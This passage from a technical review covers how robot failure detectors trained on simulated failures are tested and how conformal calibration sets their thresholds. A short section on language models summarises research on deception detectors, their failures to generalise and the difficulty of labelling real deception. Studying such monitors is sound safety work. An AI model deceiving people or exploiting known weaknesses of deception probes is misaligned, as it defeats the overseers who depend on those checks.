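| Failures accepted (miss rate) | 13% | 17% |
| Successes rejected (false-alarm rate) | 6% | 71% |

Grislain and colleagues interpret the drop in recall as difficulty recognising real failures. But they define success as the positive class, so recall is the share of successes that the model recognises. By that definition, the model still caught most failures, while its false-alarm rate rose about twelvefold. If failure were the positive class, the miss rate on real recordings would be 71%. A team reporting such a test should therefore give both error rates by name rather than recall alone.

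Their other transfer test, on 400 failures from a different simulator, could not have revealed the false alarms because it contained no successes. The model detected 89% of the failures, but a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

The real recordings in *I-FailSense* also contain no physical failures, because the robot completed some task in each one. *Guardian* tests the released model on recordings of a real arm running on its own, with roughly equal numbers of successful and failed actions. The model's accuracy was 0.47, no better than guessing.

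*Guardian* also compares training sources. Training a vision-language model on simulated failures alone raised its accuracy on simulated tests from 0.65 to 0.82, but on three sets of real recordings its accuracy went from 0.65 to 0.69, from 0.73 to 0.72 and from 0.75 to 0.66. Adding failures made by editing real recordings raised accuracy on those three sets to 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85. So the simulated failures were useful in combination with real images, but testing in the same simulator greatly overstated how much they helped on their own.

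In *TIMID*, Gallego, Salanova and colleagues (2026) studied timing mistakes, where each action is correct but comes at the wrong moment. Teams of small wheeled robots moved around an arena with a toy lion and a green ball. One rule forbade them to visit both objects at once, and another required them to visit the ball before the lion. The researchers trained the detectors on simulated videos and tested them on real ones without further training.

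On simulated videos, F1 was 49.1 out of 100 for the first rule and 42.0 for the second. On real videos, it fell to 26.8, though the four other methods scored only between 11.7 and 15.5. Recall was 36% and 37% on simulated videos and 19% on real videos, so the detector flagged about half as large a share of the mistaken footage.

The real test had only eight videos, four of them with mistakes. Gallego and colleagues score individual frames, which produces many more data points, but frames from the same video are far from independent. Even if a detector caught the mistake in all four videos, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 53%. Frame scores also can't be converted into a miss rate for whole mistakes, because a detector that flags only one frame of each mistake catches every mistake but has very low frame-level recall.

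Simulated tests can still help a team choose between detectors. *FailBench* (2026) compares 13 detectors on real and simulated recordings and finds almost the same ranking on both, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Scores were only 1.3 points higher in simulation on average, a much smaller gap than in *I-FailSense* or *TIMID*. But the detectors' scores differed more on real recordings, and even a correct ranking does not show the top detector's miss rate.

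A simulated test also does not reveal failures that the simulator cannot produce. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested the same perturbations on a simulated robot and a physical one. The simulator predicted 67% of the physical failures. Another 28 perturbations looked harmless in simulation but sent the physical robot out of bounds.

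### TAIL-Safe's 0.84%

Ahmed and Begum report a much lower miss rate for TAIL-Safe, their critic for a robot arm that picks up sweets and places objects in a bowl. Its false-safe rate is 0.84% and its false-alarm rate is 1.58%. They describe the test data as held out, but the figures appear to come from the digital twin instead of the real robot.

The same two error rates appear in an analysis of 270 rollouts, of which 152 were safe and 118 unsafe. According to an appendix, 270 rollouts with the same split were used to train WeightNet, a network that supplies the safety margin the critic learns from. WeightNet combines three scores, for whether the object is visible, whether it looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it.

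If these are the same rollouts, the 0.84% mainly measures how well the critic reproduces the method's own safety score on data that helped define that score. It doesn't measure whether the score matches real outcomes. The analysis covers 26,977 state-action pairs, but pairs from the same rollout are closely related. Even if the critic missed none of 118 independent unsafe rollouts, that would only support a claim that its miss rate is at most 2.5% inside the twin.

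The real-robot runs are better evidence. For each of the two tasks, Ahmed and Begum report 50 runs without the safety system and 50 with it, after moving objects by up to 5 cm and turning them by up to 30 degrees. Without it, the robot succeeded in 25% of runs on one task and 20% on the other. With it, the robot succeeded in all 100 runs. The 25% figure must be rounded or based on a different number of runs, since a quarter of 50 is not a whole number.

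If the protected runs were as difficult as the unprotected ones, about 77 of them would have failed without help. No failures in 77 gives an upper bound of 3.8% on the share of such runs that fail despite the safety system. This is a strong result for the policy, critic and recovery method together, but it doesn't measure the critic's miss rate, because a run can still succeed after the critic accepts a hazardous action if the critic rejects a later one in time or the policy recovers by itself. To measure the critic alone, the team would need to run it on recordings of the unprotected failures and check how many it would have rejected and how early. The reported warning times are inconsistent. One passage gives an average of 410 milliseconds before failure, and another gives 23 milliseconds, which is less than one step of the robot's controller.

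Ahmed and Begum also compare the twin directly with reality. The twin predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. A critic that copied the twin's predictions perfectly would miss those failures, so its miss rate on real grasps would be about ten times the 0.84% figure. They do not say how many failures the 8% is based on, and its uncertainty depends on that number. The exact 95% interval would be 1% to 26% for 2 of 25 failures, and 4% to 15% for 8 of 100.

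The 8% is hard to reconcile with the perfect real-robot record if every hazard was a grasp failure of this sort, because the chance of no failures in 77 runs would be only about 0.2%. Perhaps the critic is more cautious than the twin near contact, or most of the prevented failures were of other kinds, such as reaching for the wrong object. Running the critic on the misjudged grasps would show which explanation is right.

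### Deception in language models

Real failures are also scarce for detectors of deception in language models, and researchers often cannot tell whether an example is real deception. A dropped parcel is plainly a failure, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that strategic deception depends on what a model believes and intends, and that existing test sets do not establish either. Researchers often obtain false statements by giving a model a deceptive role. When one test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard concealing a security breach, it answered with stage directions, as if writing fiction. When a prompt said that Gemini was a different company's model, it seemed to accept this, so its false claims about its identity may not have been lies. It is also uncertain whether detectors trained on such examples work on other kinds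 of deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and finds that those trained to recognise instructions to deceive did not consistently rank actual lies in a game. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricting probes to a few directions in the activations brought their performance on three new datasets close to that of probes trained on those datasets. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but argue that nobody can test this without examples that researchers can label confidently.

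## Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal calibration uses held-out failures to choose the critic's threshold, rather than to test one the team has already fixed. It bounds the average miss rate even if the critic learned the wrong boundary from its synthetic data.

The braking critic is an easy case, because it ranks states perfectly and only its threshold is wrong. At 10 m/s it accepts the hazards between 6.4 and 8.5 m from the obstacle. Suppose the team has recordings of 30 crashes at that speed, from distances spread at random between 0 and 8.5 m. Without measuring the friction, the team can lower the threshold to the lowest score among these crashes. The critic will then reject every state up to the most distant recorded crash, which on average is 8.2 m from the obstacle. About 3% of hazards lie beyond that distance.

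### The procedure and its proof

The team first freezes the critic. It then needs one score for each held-out failure, with higher scores meaning more danger. For a recording with many steps, this can be the highest score the critic gives while the arm can still save the parcel, since one rejection in that period is enough. With n failures and a target miss rate δ, the steps are:

1. Sort the n scores from least to most alarming.
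2. Compute k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. Set the threshold τ at the k-th lowest score.
4. In use, reject any action that scores τ or more.

With 99 failures and a 5% target, for example, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and four of the recorded failures fall below it.

The proof only needs the rank of the next hazard. Put its score in a list with the n calibration scores. If all n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list, so each position has probability 1/(n + 1). The filter accepts the new hazard only if it scores below τ, which puts it among the k lowest of the n + 1. Hence

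P(accepting a new hazard) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ δ

Ties are harmless because the filter rejects a hazard that scores exactly τ. The argument does not depend on the critic's quality.

If k rounds down to zero, there is no k-th score to use. The procedure therefore needs δ(n + 1) ≥ 1, or n ≥ 1/δ − 1, which is 19 failures for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With 30 failures, the warehouse team can't use a target below 1/31, about 3.2%. A 5% target would give the team the same threshold as a target of 1/31, since 0.05 × 31 is 1.55, which rounds down to 1.

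Stricter targets require rejecting a large share of safe actions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove that a rule based only on the order of the scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)δ to guarantee a miss rate of δ with n failures. For a 1% target with 30 failures, that is 69%. A team could get close to this limit by randomly choosing, 69% of the time, to reject everything, and otherwise using the lowest score among the 30 failures as its threshold.

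### What has to be exchangeable

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Luo and colleagues argue that exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence, suits robots. Moments from a single drive are closely related, but any one of them can still be exchangeable with a calibration set taken from other drives. Because moments from the same drive are related, misses may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that this clustering matters little to one driver, who will rarely face two collisions, but matters more to a company with a large fleet.

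Only the unsafe cases have to be exchangeable, because the rule ignores safe ones. A team can therefore collect unsafe cases on purpose and calibrate on far more of them than ordinary operation would produce. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe cases from their data to raise the share of unsafe ones, the results did not change noticeably.

The warehouse team has a harder problem because its failures come from earlier arms and bench tests, while the next hazard will come from the current arm. If bench-test failures are more obvious than those on the warehouse floor, the next hazard will tend to rank lower than it would by chance, and the miss rate can exceed the bound.

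### An average over calibration sets

The bound is a marginal guarantee, so it averages over both new hazards and the calibration sets the team might have collected. In practice the team has one calibration set and one threshold, so the critic has a fixed true miss rate that can be above or below the target. If failures are independent and no scores are tied, this rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution across possible calibration sets, with mean k/(n + 1).

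When k is 1, the threshold is the lowest calibration score, so the true miss rate exceeds m only if none of the n failures came from the lowest-scoring fraction m of hazards. The probability of that is (1 − m)^n. With 19 failures and a 5% target, the true miss rate exceeds 5% in 38% of calibration draws (0.95^19) and exceeds 14.6% in one draw in 20. The average is still 5% because the rate is lower in the other draws.

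For the warehouse arm, the average miss rate is 3.2%, but there is a 21% chance that the true rate is above 5% and a 5% chance that it is above 9.5%. The 9.5% figure matches the binomial bound for 30 failures and no misses because both calculations use the same formula. Setting the threshold at the lowest of 59 scores leaves only a 4.8% chance of a miss rate above 5%. With 19 failures, the team can promise a miss rate of at most 5% on average over the calibration sets it might have drawn, but it needs 59 to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5% for the set it has.

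Collecting more failures does not provide this confidence if the team keeps recomputing k. With 59 failures and a 5% target, the conformal rule gives k = 3, and the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 43%, slightly higher than with 19 failures. Larger calibration sets do reduce how far the true miss rate typically exceeds the target, as its standard deviation falls from 4.8 percentage points with 19 failures to 0.9 points with 599.

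Luo and colleagues present sample size as a major advantage of their method. They put its requirement on the order of 1/ε failures for a target of ε, compared with 1/ε² for standard statistical analysis. The second figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the gap between an observed rate and the true one without regard to how large the rate is. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below ε, it requires at least

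ln(20) / (2ε²)

failures, even if the critic misses none of them. They call the inequality the tightest possible up to constants. That is fair for rates near one half, where outcomes vary most, but results vary much less when the miss rate is close to zero. An exact binomial calculation with no misses requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) failures, which is roughly 3/ε.

| Target miss rate | Conformal, on average | Exact binomial, 95% confidence | Hoeffding, 95% confidence |
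|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |

Conformal calibration therefore requires about a third as many failures, but the team gives up the confidence statement. The binomial column assumes the critic misses no failures, and if its true miss rate were just below the target, the team would need many more failures to prove it.

### Miss rates and false alarms in experiments

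Luo and colleagues tested a driver-warning system on recorded drives. An existing program forecast the paths of nearby vehicles, and the score was the predicted distance to them, weighted so that vehicles straight ahead counted as closer. A case was unsafe if the actual distance later fell below a limit, so near approaches stood in for crashes. They calibrated the system on 50 to 70 unsafe cases from drives in Boston and Singapore. The average miss rate was within one or two percentage points of the target, and the false alarm rate stayed well below 1%.

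These averages cover 100 random splits of the data, and results varied considerably between splits. On a second dataset, with about 50 unsafe cases for calibration, the miss rate at a 2% target had a variance of 0.00096. That is a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the target, although Luo and colleagues describe such variances as very low. The limited number of unsafe test cases causes part of that spread, and the Beta distribution accounts for much of the rest.

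Their second experiment used a network that predicts whether a robot's grasp will succeed, on a dataset of synthetic objects. At a 5% target, the warning system missed 5% of failed grasps and rejected 11% of good ones. At a 10% target, it missed 10% and rejected 4%. When they replaced the network's predictions with random numbers, the system still met the target for missed failures but rejected between 90% and 95% of good grasps. Meeting a conformal target is therefore not evidence that a critic has learned anything, so a team also has to check how often it raises false alarms.

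Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, give the clearest example on a real robot. An arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a world model predicted the probability of a spill. A camera-only model predicted a probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. Kim et al. calibrated a cut-off on 50 recorded spills with a 12% target, so k was 6. The cut-off was a predicted probability of 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for a model that also used a touch sensor.

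In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let through 7 spills (14%), which is consistent with the target. But when the bottle was empty and tilting it was harmless, the camera-only filter intervened in 82% of 50 trials, compared with 40% for the filter with touch. The camera could not see inside the bottle, so calibration compensated by making that filter stop the arm most of the time.

Calibration also uses up failures that could have helped train the critic. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by using the same failures for both. A person watches flights of a simulated quadcopter and stops any that look unsafe, and the system later raises an alert when the quadcopter enters a state close to one of those failures. To calibrate the distance that counts as close, the researchers measure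 how far each recorded failure is from its nearest neighbour among the others. Adding a new failure could only shorten these distances, so using the old distances errs towards more alerts.

All 25 failures in one of their experiments could therefore serve both purposes, which allows a level as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, separated safe from unsafe flights about as well, but it needed 10 of the 25 failures for calibration, so its lowest level was 1/11, or 9.1%. In this experiment and in another that used camera images and 30 failures, the average miss rate stayed within the target. The system raised fewer false alarms when its score also included the distance to the nearest safe state.

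A warning must also come early enough to prevent the failure. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) let the user choose how long before a failure the warning must come, and they prove an upper limit on the rate of failures without such a warning. The proof again requires calibration and test episodes to be exchangeable. When they broke this condition in experiments, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose fairly gradually. Their tests included a simulated walking humanoid and a simulated quadcopter avoiding obstacles.

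### A filter that met its target and missed the block

An average over hazards can hide a kind of hazard that the filter handles badly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a test in which this happens. A simulated ball moves through a U-shaped maze with one extra block in a random place. The ball's position and speed are measured directly, but the block appears only in the camera images. Each action is five consecutive pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, it makes the ball brake. An action counts as a hazard if the ball hits the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

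This kind of filter takes a latent as input instead of the images themselves. A latent is the list of numbers into which a network compresses its observations, so the filter cannot use any information the network drops. Mootz and colleagues compared three latents: one from a world model trained without safety labels, one from a world model also trained to predict those labels, and one from a separate network trained only on the labels. They put the same small classifier on top of each.

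They generated the calibration and test episodes after fixing all models and settings, and took one hazard from each of the 598 calibration episodes that contained any. With a 2% target, k is ⌊0.02 × 599⌋ = 11, so the threshold was the 11th-lowest score and the bound was 11/599, or 1.84%.

| Measure | World model alone | World model with safety labels | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|---|
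| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |

All three filters met the target within sampling error, but the first accepted 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. Such hazards made up at most about 12% of the total, even assuming they were the only ones it accepted, so accepting many of them barely affected the average. In a maze where half of all hazards came from the block, the same filter would accept at least 7.6% of all hazards.

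Mootz and colleagues showed why with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The ball, goal and action were the same, but the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter gave both scenes the same decision in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's latent had not kept it. Training the world model on safety labels helped only a little, while the separate network distinguished the hazardous scene from the safe one in most pairs.

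The overlap measures this loss of information using recorded data, without building special scenes. Mootz and colleagues divided the latents into 100 groups of similar latents and the actions into 9 groups of similar actions, then sorted the recorded transitions into cells, one for each pair of groups. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. If a filter must give one decision per cell and refuse every recorded hazard, this is the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse, because it has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard.

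The overlap depends on how finely one divides the data. With 200 groups of latents instead of 100, it fell to 84–86% for the first latent and 37% for the third. It is also far higher than the false-alarm rates of the trained filters, which can make different decisions within a group. The overlap is therefore better for comparing latents than for predicting how often a filter will refuse safe actions. Refusals also have causes other than lost information. The same classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the exact state from the simulator, more than it did with the separate safety network.

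A team that wants a bound for each kind of hazard, called a conditional guarantee, can calibrate on each kind separately. Each group then needs 1/δ − 1 failures of its own, so a 2% bound on block hazards would require 49 block failures. The warehouse team's 20 slips, 7 collisions and 3 burst boxes support bounds of 4.8%, 12.5% and 25%. Since the kind of hazard isn't known in advance, the filter has to use the lowest of the three thresholds. For the arm, that is the lowest of all 30 scores, the same threshold as before, so calibrating separately only shows how weak the guarantee is for collisions and burst boxes. The method can't usefully be extended to ever finer groups, because a rule that guaranteed the bound at every individual state, with no assumptions about the data, would have to reject nearly everything.

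Conformal prediction doesn't bound the miss rate for hazards that are absent from the calibration set. Feldman and colleagues varied how often their quadcopter started in each half of a room, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. With a 5% target and 25 failures, the miss rate stayed near 5% as long as the calibration data contained both kinds of collision, even in a 25:75 mix. When the calibration data lacked one kind, the miss rate climbed steeply as that kind became more common at test time. The hazard also has to be visible to the critic. In the maze, the calibration data included block hazards, but the filter still missed many of them because its latent no longer encoded the block.

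If wet boxes again make up a tenth of the arm's future hazards but none of its recorded failures, the bound on the average miss rate rises from 3.2% to about 13%.

### Random actions and planned ones

Mootz and colleagues calibrated on hazards produced by random actions, but in use a planner chooses the actions. Random pushes partly cancel out, while the planner held one push for all five steps and aimed for a goal. It also used the first world model, whose latent did not contain the block, so its plans did not account for the block. Without a filter, 37% of 150 planned episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The block accounted for 23% of these contacts, about twice its largest possible share of the hazards used to test the filters. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the planner ran into the filter's blind spot more often than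 random actions did.

With the filter on the separate safety network, the share of episodes with contacts fell from 48% to 7%, and the planner reached the goal in 72% of the episodes where this was possible, as often as without a filter. With the filter on the first latent, the share with contacts fell to 4%, but the planner reached the goal 39% of the time and got stuck in 61% of episodes. Some of this filter's reduction in contacts probably comes from the ball not getting far enough to hit anything.

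The 2% target does not limit the share of episodes that end in contact, because one episode can contain many hazards. After a refusal, the ball brakes and the planner tries again. If the planner proposed 20 hazards in one episode and each had an independent 2% chance of acceptance, the filter would accept at least one 33% of the time. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to planned actions for future work.

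The mismatch is worse when the planner is designed to avoid what the filter will reject. Feldman and colleagues started with a simulated quadcopter that collided with obstacles in 52% of flights. They used 25 failures to calibrate a region of suspected unsafe states, with a target miss rate of 10%, then had the planner avoid that region. If the alerts had still caught 90% of failures, and avoiding the region had prevented all of those, about 5% of flights would have ended in a collision. The actual rate over 50 flights was 32%. The quadcopter now tended to hit the corners of obstacles, just outside the region. Because the planner stayed out of the region, almost all the remaining collisions occurred at states the system had not flagged, so its miss rate on these new failures was close to 100%.

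They got better results by leaving the planner alone until the first alert, then switching to a backup controller that steered the quadcopter towards an earlier safe flight. Until that alert, the quadcopter behaves as it did when the team collected the failures, so the calibration still applies. The collision rate was 14%, partly because the backup controller can also fail. The spill trials met the same condition, since Kim and colleagues ended each one when the filter first intervened.

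Feldman and colleagues also trained a safety critic on the same small dataset and paired it with a recovery policy that chose the actions with the lowest predicted risk. The collision rate barely changed, at 50%. They suspect the recovery policy picked unfamiliar actions that the critic wrongly scored as low-risk. They used 25 failures, while the method they adapted originally used several hundred.

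### Why the calibration failures cannot test the threshold

With the threshold at the lowest of the 30 scores, any critic catches all 30 failures, even one that scores at random. With k = 3, the threshold is the third-lowest score, so any critic misses exactly two. These counts are the same whether or not the recorded failures resemble the next hazard, so they provide no evidence about the assumption behind the bound.

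Cross-validation does not help. If the team sets the threshold at the lowest of 29 scores, tests it on the remaining failure and repeats this for all 30, any critic will miss exactly one failure, the one with the lowest score, barring ties.

An independent test needs failures that were not used for calibration. If the team uses 15 failures for calibration and 15 for testing, the lowest target miss rate that calibration can support is 1/16, or 6.3%, and a perfect score on the test half gives the same 18.1% upper bound as before. Splitting so few failures weakens both results considerably, but the test half can now reveal whether the threshold misses more failures than the calibration half suggested.

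A split by origin is more informative than a random one. Feldman and colleagues suggest something similar for failures labelled by two people, which is to calibrate on one person's labels and check the result on the other's. Suppose 15 of the warehouse failures come from bench tests and 15 from earlier arms. The team sets the threshold at the lowest bench-test score and counts how many of the other 15 fall below it. If all 30 were exchangeable, the chance of four or more would be

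(15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) = 5.0%

A count that high would be a good reason not to rely on bench tests for the threshold. A lower count would support using them, but less strongly, because both groups of failures predate the current arm and its policy.

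## Using synthetic failures in the calibration itself

Thirty real failures are too few for a conformal target below 3.2%, but a simulator can produce hundreds more failures overnight. The team might want to use simulated failures to set the threshold too. The 500 rollouts that trained the critic are unsuitable, because a critic usually gives higher risk scores to failures it trained on than to new ones. Suppose the team generates 500 new failures instead. With a 1% target, k is ⌊0.01 × 501⌋ = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest simulated score.

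On average, this threshold misses at most 1% of simulated failures. For real ones, the bound has an extra term. Let d be the total variation distance between the two score distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of scores. The scores below the threshold are one such set, so for a target δ

P(accepting a real hazard) ≤ δ + d

The braking critic's miss rate comes close to this bound. At 10 m/s, simulated crashes start up to 6.4 m from the obstacle and real ones up to 8.5 m. If the starting distances are spread evenly over each range, d is 0.25. With a 1% target, the bound is 26%, and the critic misses about 25.7% of real hazards.

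### How large the gap can be

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) measured this loss on a related problem. A network estimates a satellite's pose (its position and orientation) from a camera image, and conformal calibration puts a region around the estimate that should contain the true pose. The region was calibrated on computer-generated images and tested on photographs of a mock-up, some in diffuse light and some under a harsh lamp. The table gives the share of photographs for which the region missed the true pose.

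| Target | Diffuse light | Harsh lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 19.6% | 34.0% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 89.4% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 98.5% |

The last row implies that d was at least about 0.68 under the lamp. At the 5% target, the bound would have allowed an error rate above 70%, but the actual rate was 3.2%. The bound can be very loose because d counts differences anywhere in the scores, while the error rate depends only on the scores beyond the threshold. Checking a single target can also mislead, since the 10% result could not have been predicted from the 5% result.

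The size of the gap depends on the model as well as the simulator. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) used the same images with a deliberately simple pose estimator. Regions calibrated on synthetic images to contain the true orientation 90% of the time contained it only 9–15% of the time under the lamp and 21–38% of the time in diffuse light. A team that has measured a small gap for one critic therefore has to measure it again for the next.

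Chenni and colleagues greatly reduced the gap by using a network to make the synthetic calibration images look like real photographs. Since this changes a satellite's appearance but not its pose, the labels stay correct. At the 10% target, the error rates fell to between 6.4% and 7.6%, but at the 5% target they were slightly too high. The network learned the real style from the test photographs, without their labels, which Chenni and colleagues call a favourable setting. The warehouse team could do the same with images from its 5,000 episodes, but that would correct only the look of the cardboard, not its friction.

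### Why 30 failures cannot show that the gap is small

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far an observed distribution can be from the true one. With n independent scores and 95% confidence, the true share of scores below any threshold is within

√( ln(40) / (2n) )

of the observed share, for all thresholds at once. For 30 failures this is 0.25. Even if the real scores lined up perfectly with the simulated ones, the share of real hazards below some threshold could be 25 percentage points higher than in the simulator. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 18,400 real failures.

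The total variation distance is even harder to bound, because it compares the probabilities of every set of scores, not just the sets below a threshold. If simulated scores always ended in an even digit and real ones in an odd digit, d would be 1, even if the two distributions nearly agreed at every threshold. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating d as impractical when the two densities are unknown.

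The team does not need to know d, however. It used the simulator to set its one threshold, so all 30 real failures are still available for a test that the critic can fail. If the critic misses none of them, the team gets the same 9.5% bound as before.

### Weighting the simulated failures

If the simulator produces the right kinds of hazard in the wrong proportions, the team can correct the calibration with weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight w(x), the density of x in the new setting divided by its density in the calibration data. For the arm, x is the state and action of a hazard. Each case then counts for

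p_i = w(x_i) / ( w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x_new) )

The threshold is the highest score for which the new case and the simulated failures below that score have a total weight of at most δ. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, after changing the mix of test cases. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 82.2% of the time. Intervals computed with the correct weights contained it 90.8% of the time.

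They knew the correct weights because they had created the shift themselves. The warehouse team would need the density of real hazards, on which it lacks data. It could use its log of safe episodes instead if every state and action led to the same outcome in the simulator as in the warehouse. The ratio for hazards would then be proportional to the ratio for all situations, and the constant would cancel out of the formula. But wrong friction in the simulator breaks this assumption, because the same corner grip holds in the simulator and slips in the warehouse.

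The weights also have to be finite. If the simulator never produces a wet box that bursts, no weight on the dry ones can correct for that. In the braking example, the cases between 6.4 and 8.5 m are hazards in reality but not in the simulator, so there are no synthetic hazards in that range to weight. Dolgov rules out the method for the satellite images because the method requires overlapping domains.

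Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, even when the weights are correct. Suppose the 500 simulated failures are 450 slips and 50 collisions, while real hazards are split evenly between the two. Each slip then gets a weight of 0.56 and each collision a weight of 5. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, estimates the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 500 weighted failures are about as informative as 180 unweighted ones.

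*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the loss of effective calibration data also depends on the target. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population but 1% of the new one, so its members have a weight of about 21. In the worst case, this would reduce the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of 21. With a 5% target, the factor is only 5.2, which is the average weight over the 5% of new cases with the largest weights. With a 1% target, the subgroup fills that whole share and the factor is 21 again, so this refinement helps least when safety targets are strict.

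Errors in the weights can also reduce coverage. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that the loss is at most half the average error in the weights. The warehouse team has 7 collisions among its 30 failures, or 23%, with an exact 95% interval of 10% to 42%. If the true share were 42%, weights based on 23% could raise the miss rate by up to 19 percentage points.

### Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference

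Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, use synthetic data without assuming anything about how it resembles real data. Their method, SPI, compares the two sets of scores by rank. Applied to the arm's 30 real and 500 simulated failures, it would work as follows:

1. Rank the new hazard's score among the 30 real ones, which gives it one of 31 possible ranks.
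2. For that rank, find a window of simulated scores that would contain the new score with probability at least 1 − β if real and simulated scores had the same distribution.
3. Replace the new score with a simulated score close to it inside the window, or with the nearest end of the window if it lies outside.
4. Apply the threshold from the simulated failures to the replacement.

Bashari and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to using the simulated threshold but keeping it between two of the real scores. Which two depends only on the sample sizes, the target and β, which they set to 0.4. For the arm with a 5% target, there is no lower limit, so the formula gives the 24th-lowest simulated score or the third-lowest real one, whichever is lower. With a 1% target, it gives the fourth-lowest simulated score or the lowest real one, again whichever is lower.

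The worst-case theorem follows from the ranks of the real scores. With the 5% target, the filter can miss a new hazard only if the hazard's score is among the three lowest of 31 real scores, including its own, so the average miss rate is at most 3/31, or 9.7%, however bad the simulator is. With the 1% target, it is at most 1/31, or 3.2%.

A second theorem, for synthetic data that resembles the real data, bounds the miss rate by δ + β + ε, where ε is an average distance between the real and synthetic distributions of the score at each rank. With β at 0.4 and a 5% target, the bound is 45% even for a perfect simulator. Bashari and colleagues note that a miss rate that high would require nearly every real score to fall outside its window. For the arm, a simpler argument gives a better bound. The threshold is never higher than the 24th-lowest simulated score, so the average miss rate is also at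 most 24/501 + d, or 4.8% + d.

The worst-case bound holds even if the team uses the real failures to choose or adjust the simulated ones. For example, the team could tune the simulator's friction until the simulated scores resemble the 30 real ones, then calibrate with those simulated scores. But the critic must not be trained on data from the tuned simulator, because its scoring has to be fixed without using the real failures.

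### A cap on the extra risk

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other statistical procedures, including hypothesis tests. Its method, GESPI, runs the same procedure three times: on the real data with error level δ, on the real data with a looser level δ + ε, where ε is an extra tolerance the user chooses, and on the real and synthetic data together with level δ. For a critic, each run gives a threshold. GESPI uses the threshold from the combined data if it lies between the other two, and otherwise uses whichever of those two is nearer to it.

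The result is therefore never more cautious than the strict real-data threshold or less cautious than the loose one. Bashari and colleagues prove that the average error is at most δ + ε for any synthetic data. For a simpler version without the limit on caution, they prove a bound of δ plus a distance between the real and synthetic cases, which is tighter when the two are similar.

With a 5% target and an ε of 5%, the options for the arm are:

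| Failures used | Threshold | Bound on the average miss rate for any simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | Lowest real score | 3.2% |
| Simulated only | 25th-lowest simulated score | None |
| Both, with SPI | 24th-lowest simulated or third-lowest real score, whichever is lower | 9.7% |
| Both, with GESPI | 26th-lowest of all 530 scores, kept between the lowest and third-lowest real scores | 9.7% |

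Adding simulated failures loosens the guarantee from 3.2% to 9.7%, but allows a higher threshold and so fewer false alarms. If the simulator is bad enough to push the threshold up to the third-lowest real score, the true miss rate also has a 5% chance of exceeding 19.5%.

With 30 real failures, the bound moves in steps of 1/31, so a small change in the tolerance ε may have no effect. With a 5% target, a tolerance of one percentage point changes nothing because both real-data runs still select the lowest score. A tolerance of two points allows the second-lowest score and a bound of 6.5%. With a 1% target, calibrating on the real failures alone would make the filter reject everything, and GESPI needs a tolerance of at least 2.2 points to do better. The threshold then cannot exceed the lowest real score, and the bound is 3.2%. Neither method can guarantee the arm a miss rate below 3.2% without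 rejecting everything or assuming something about the simulator.

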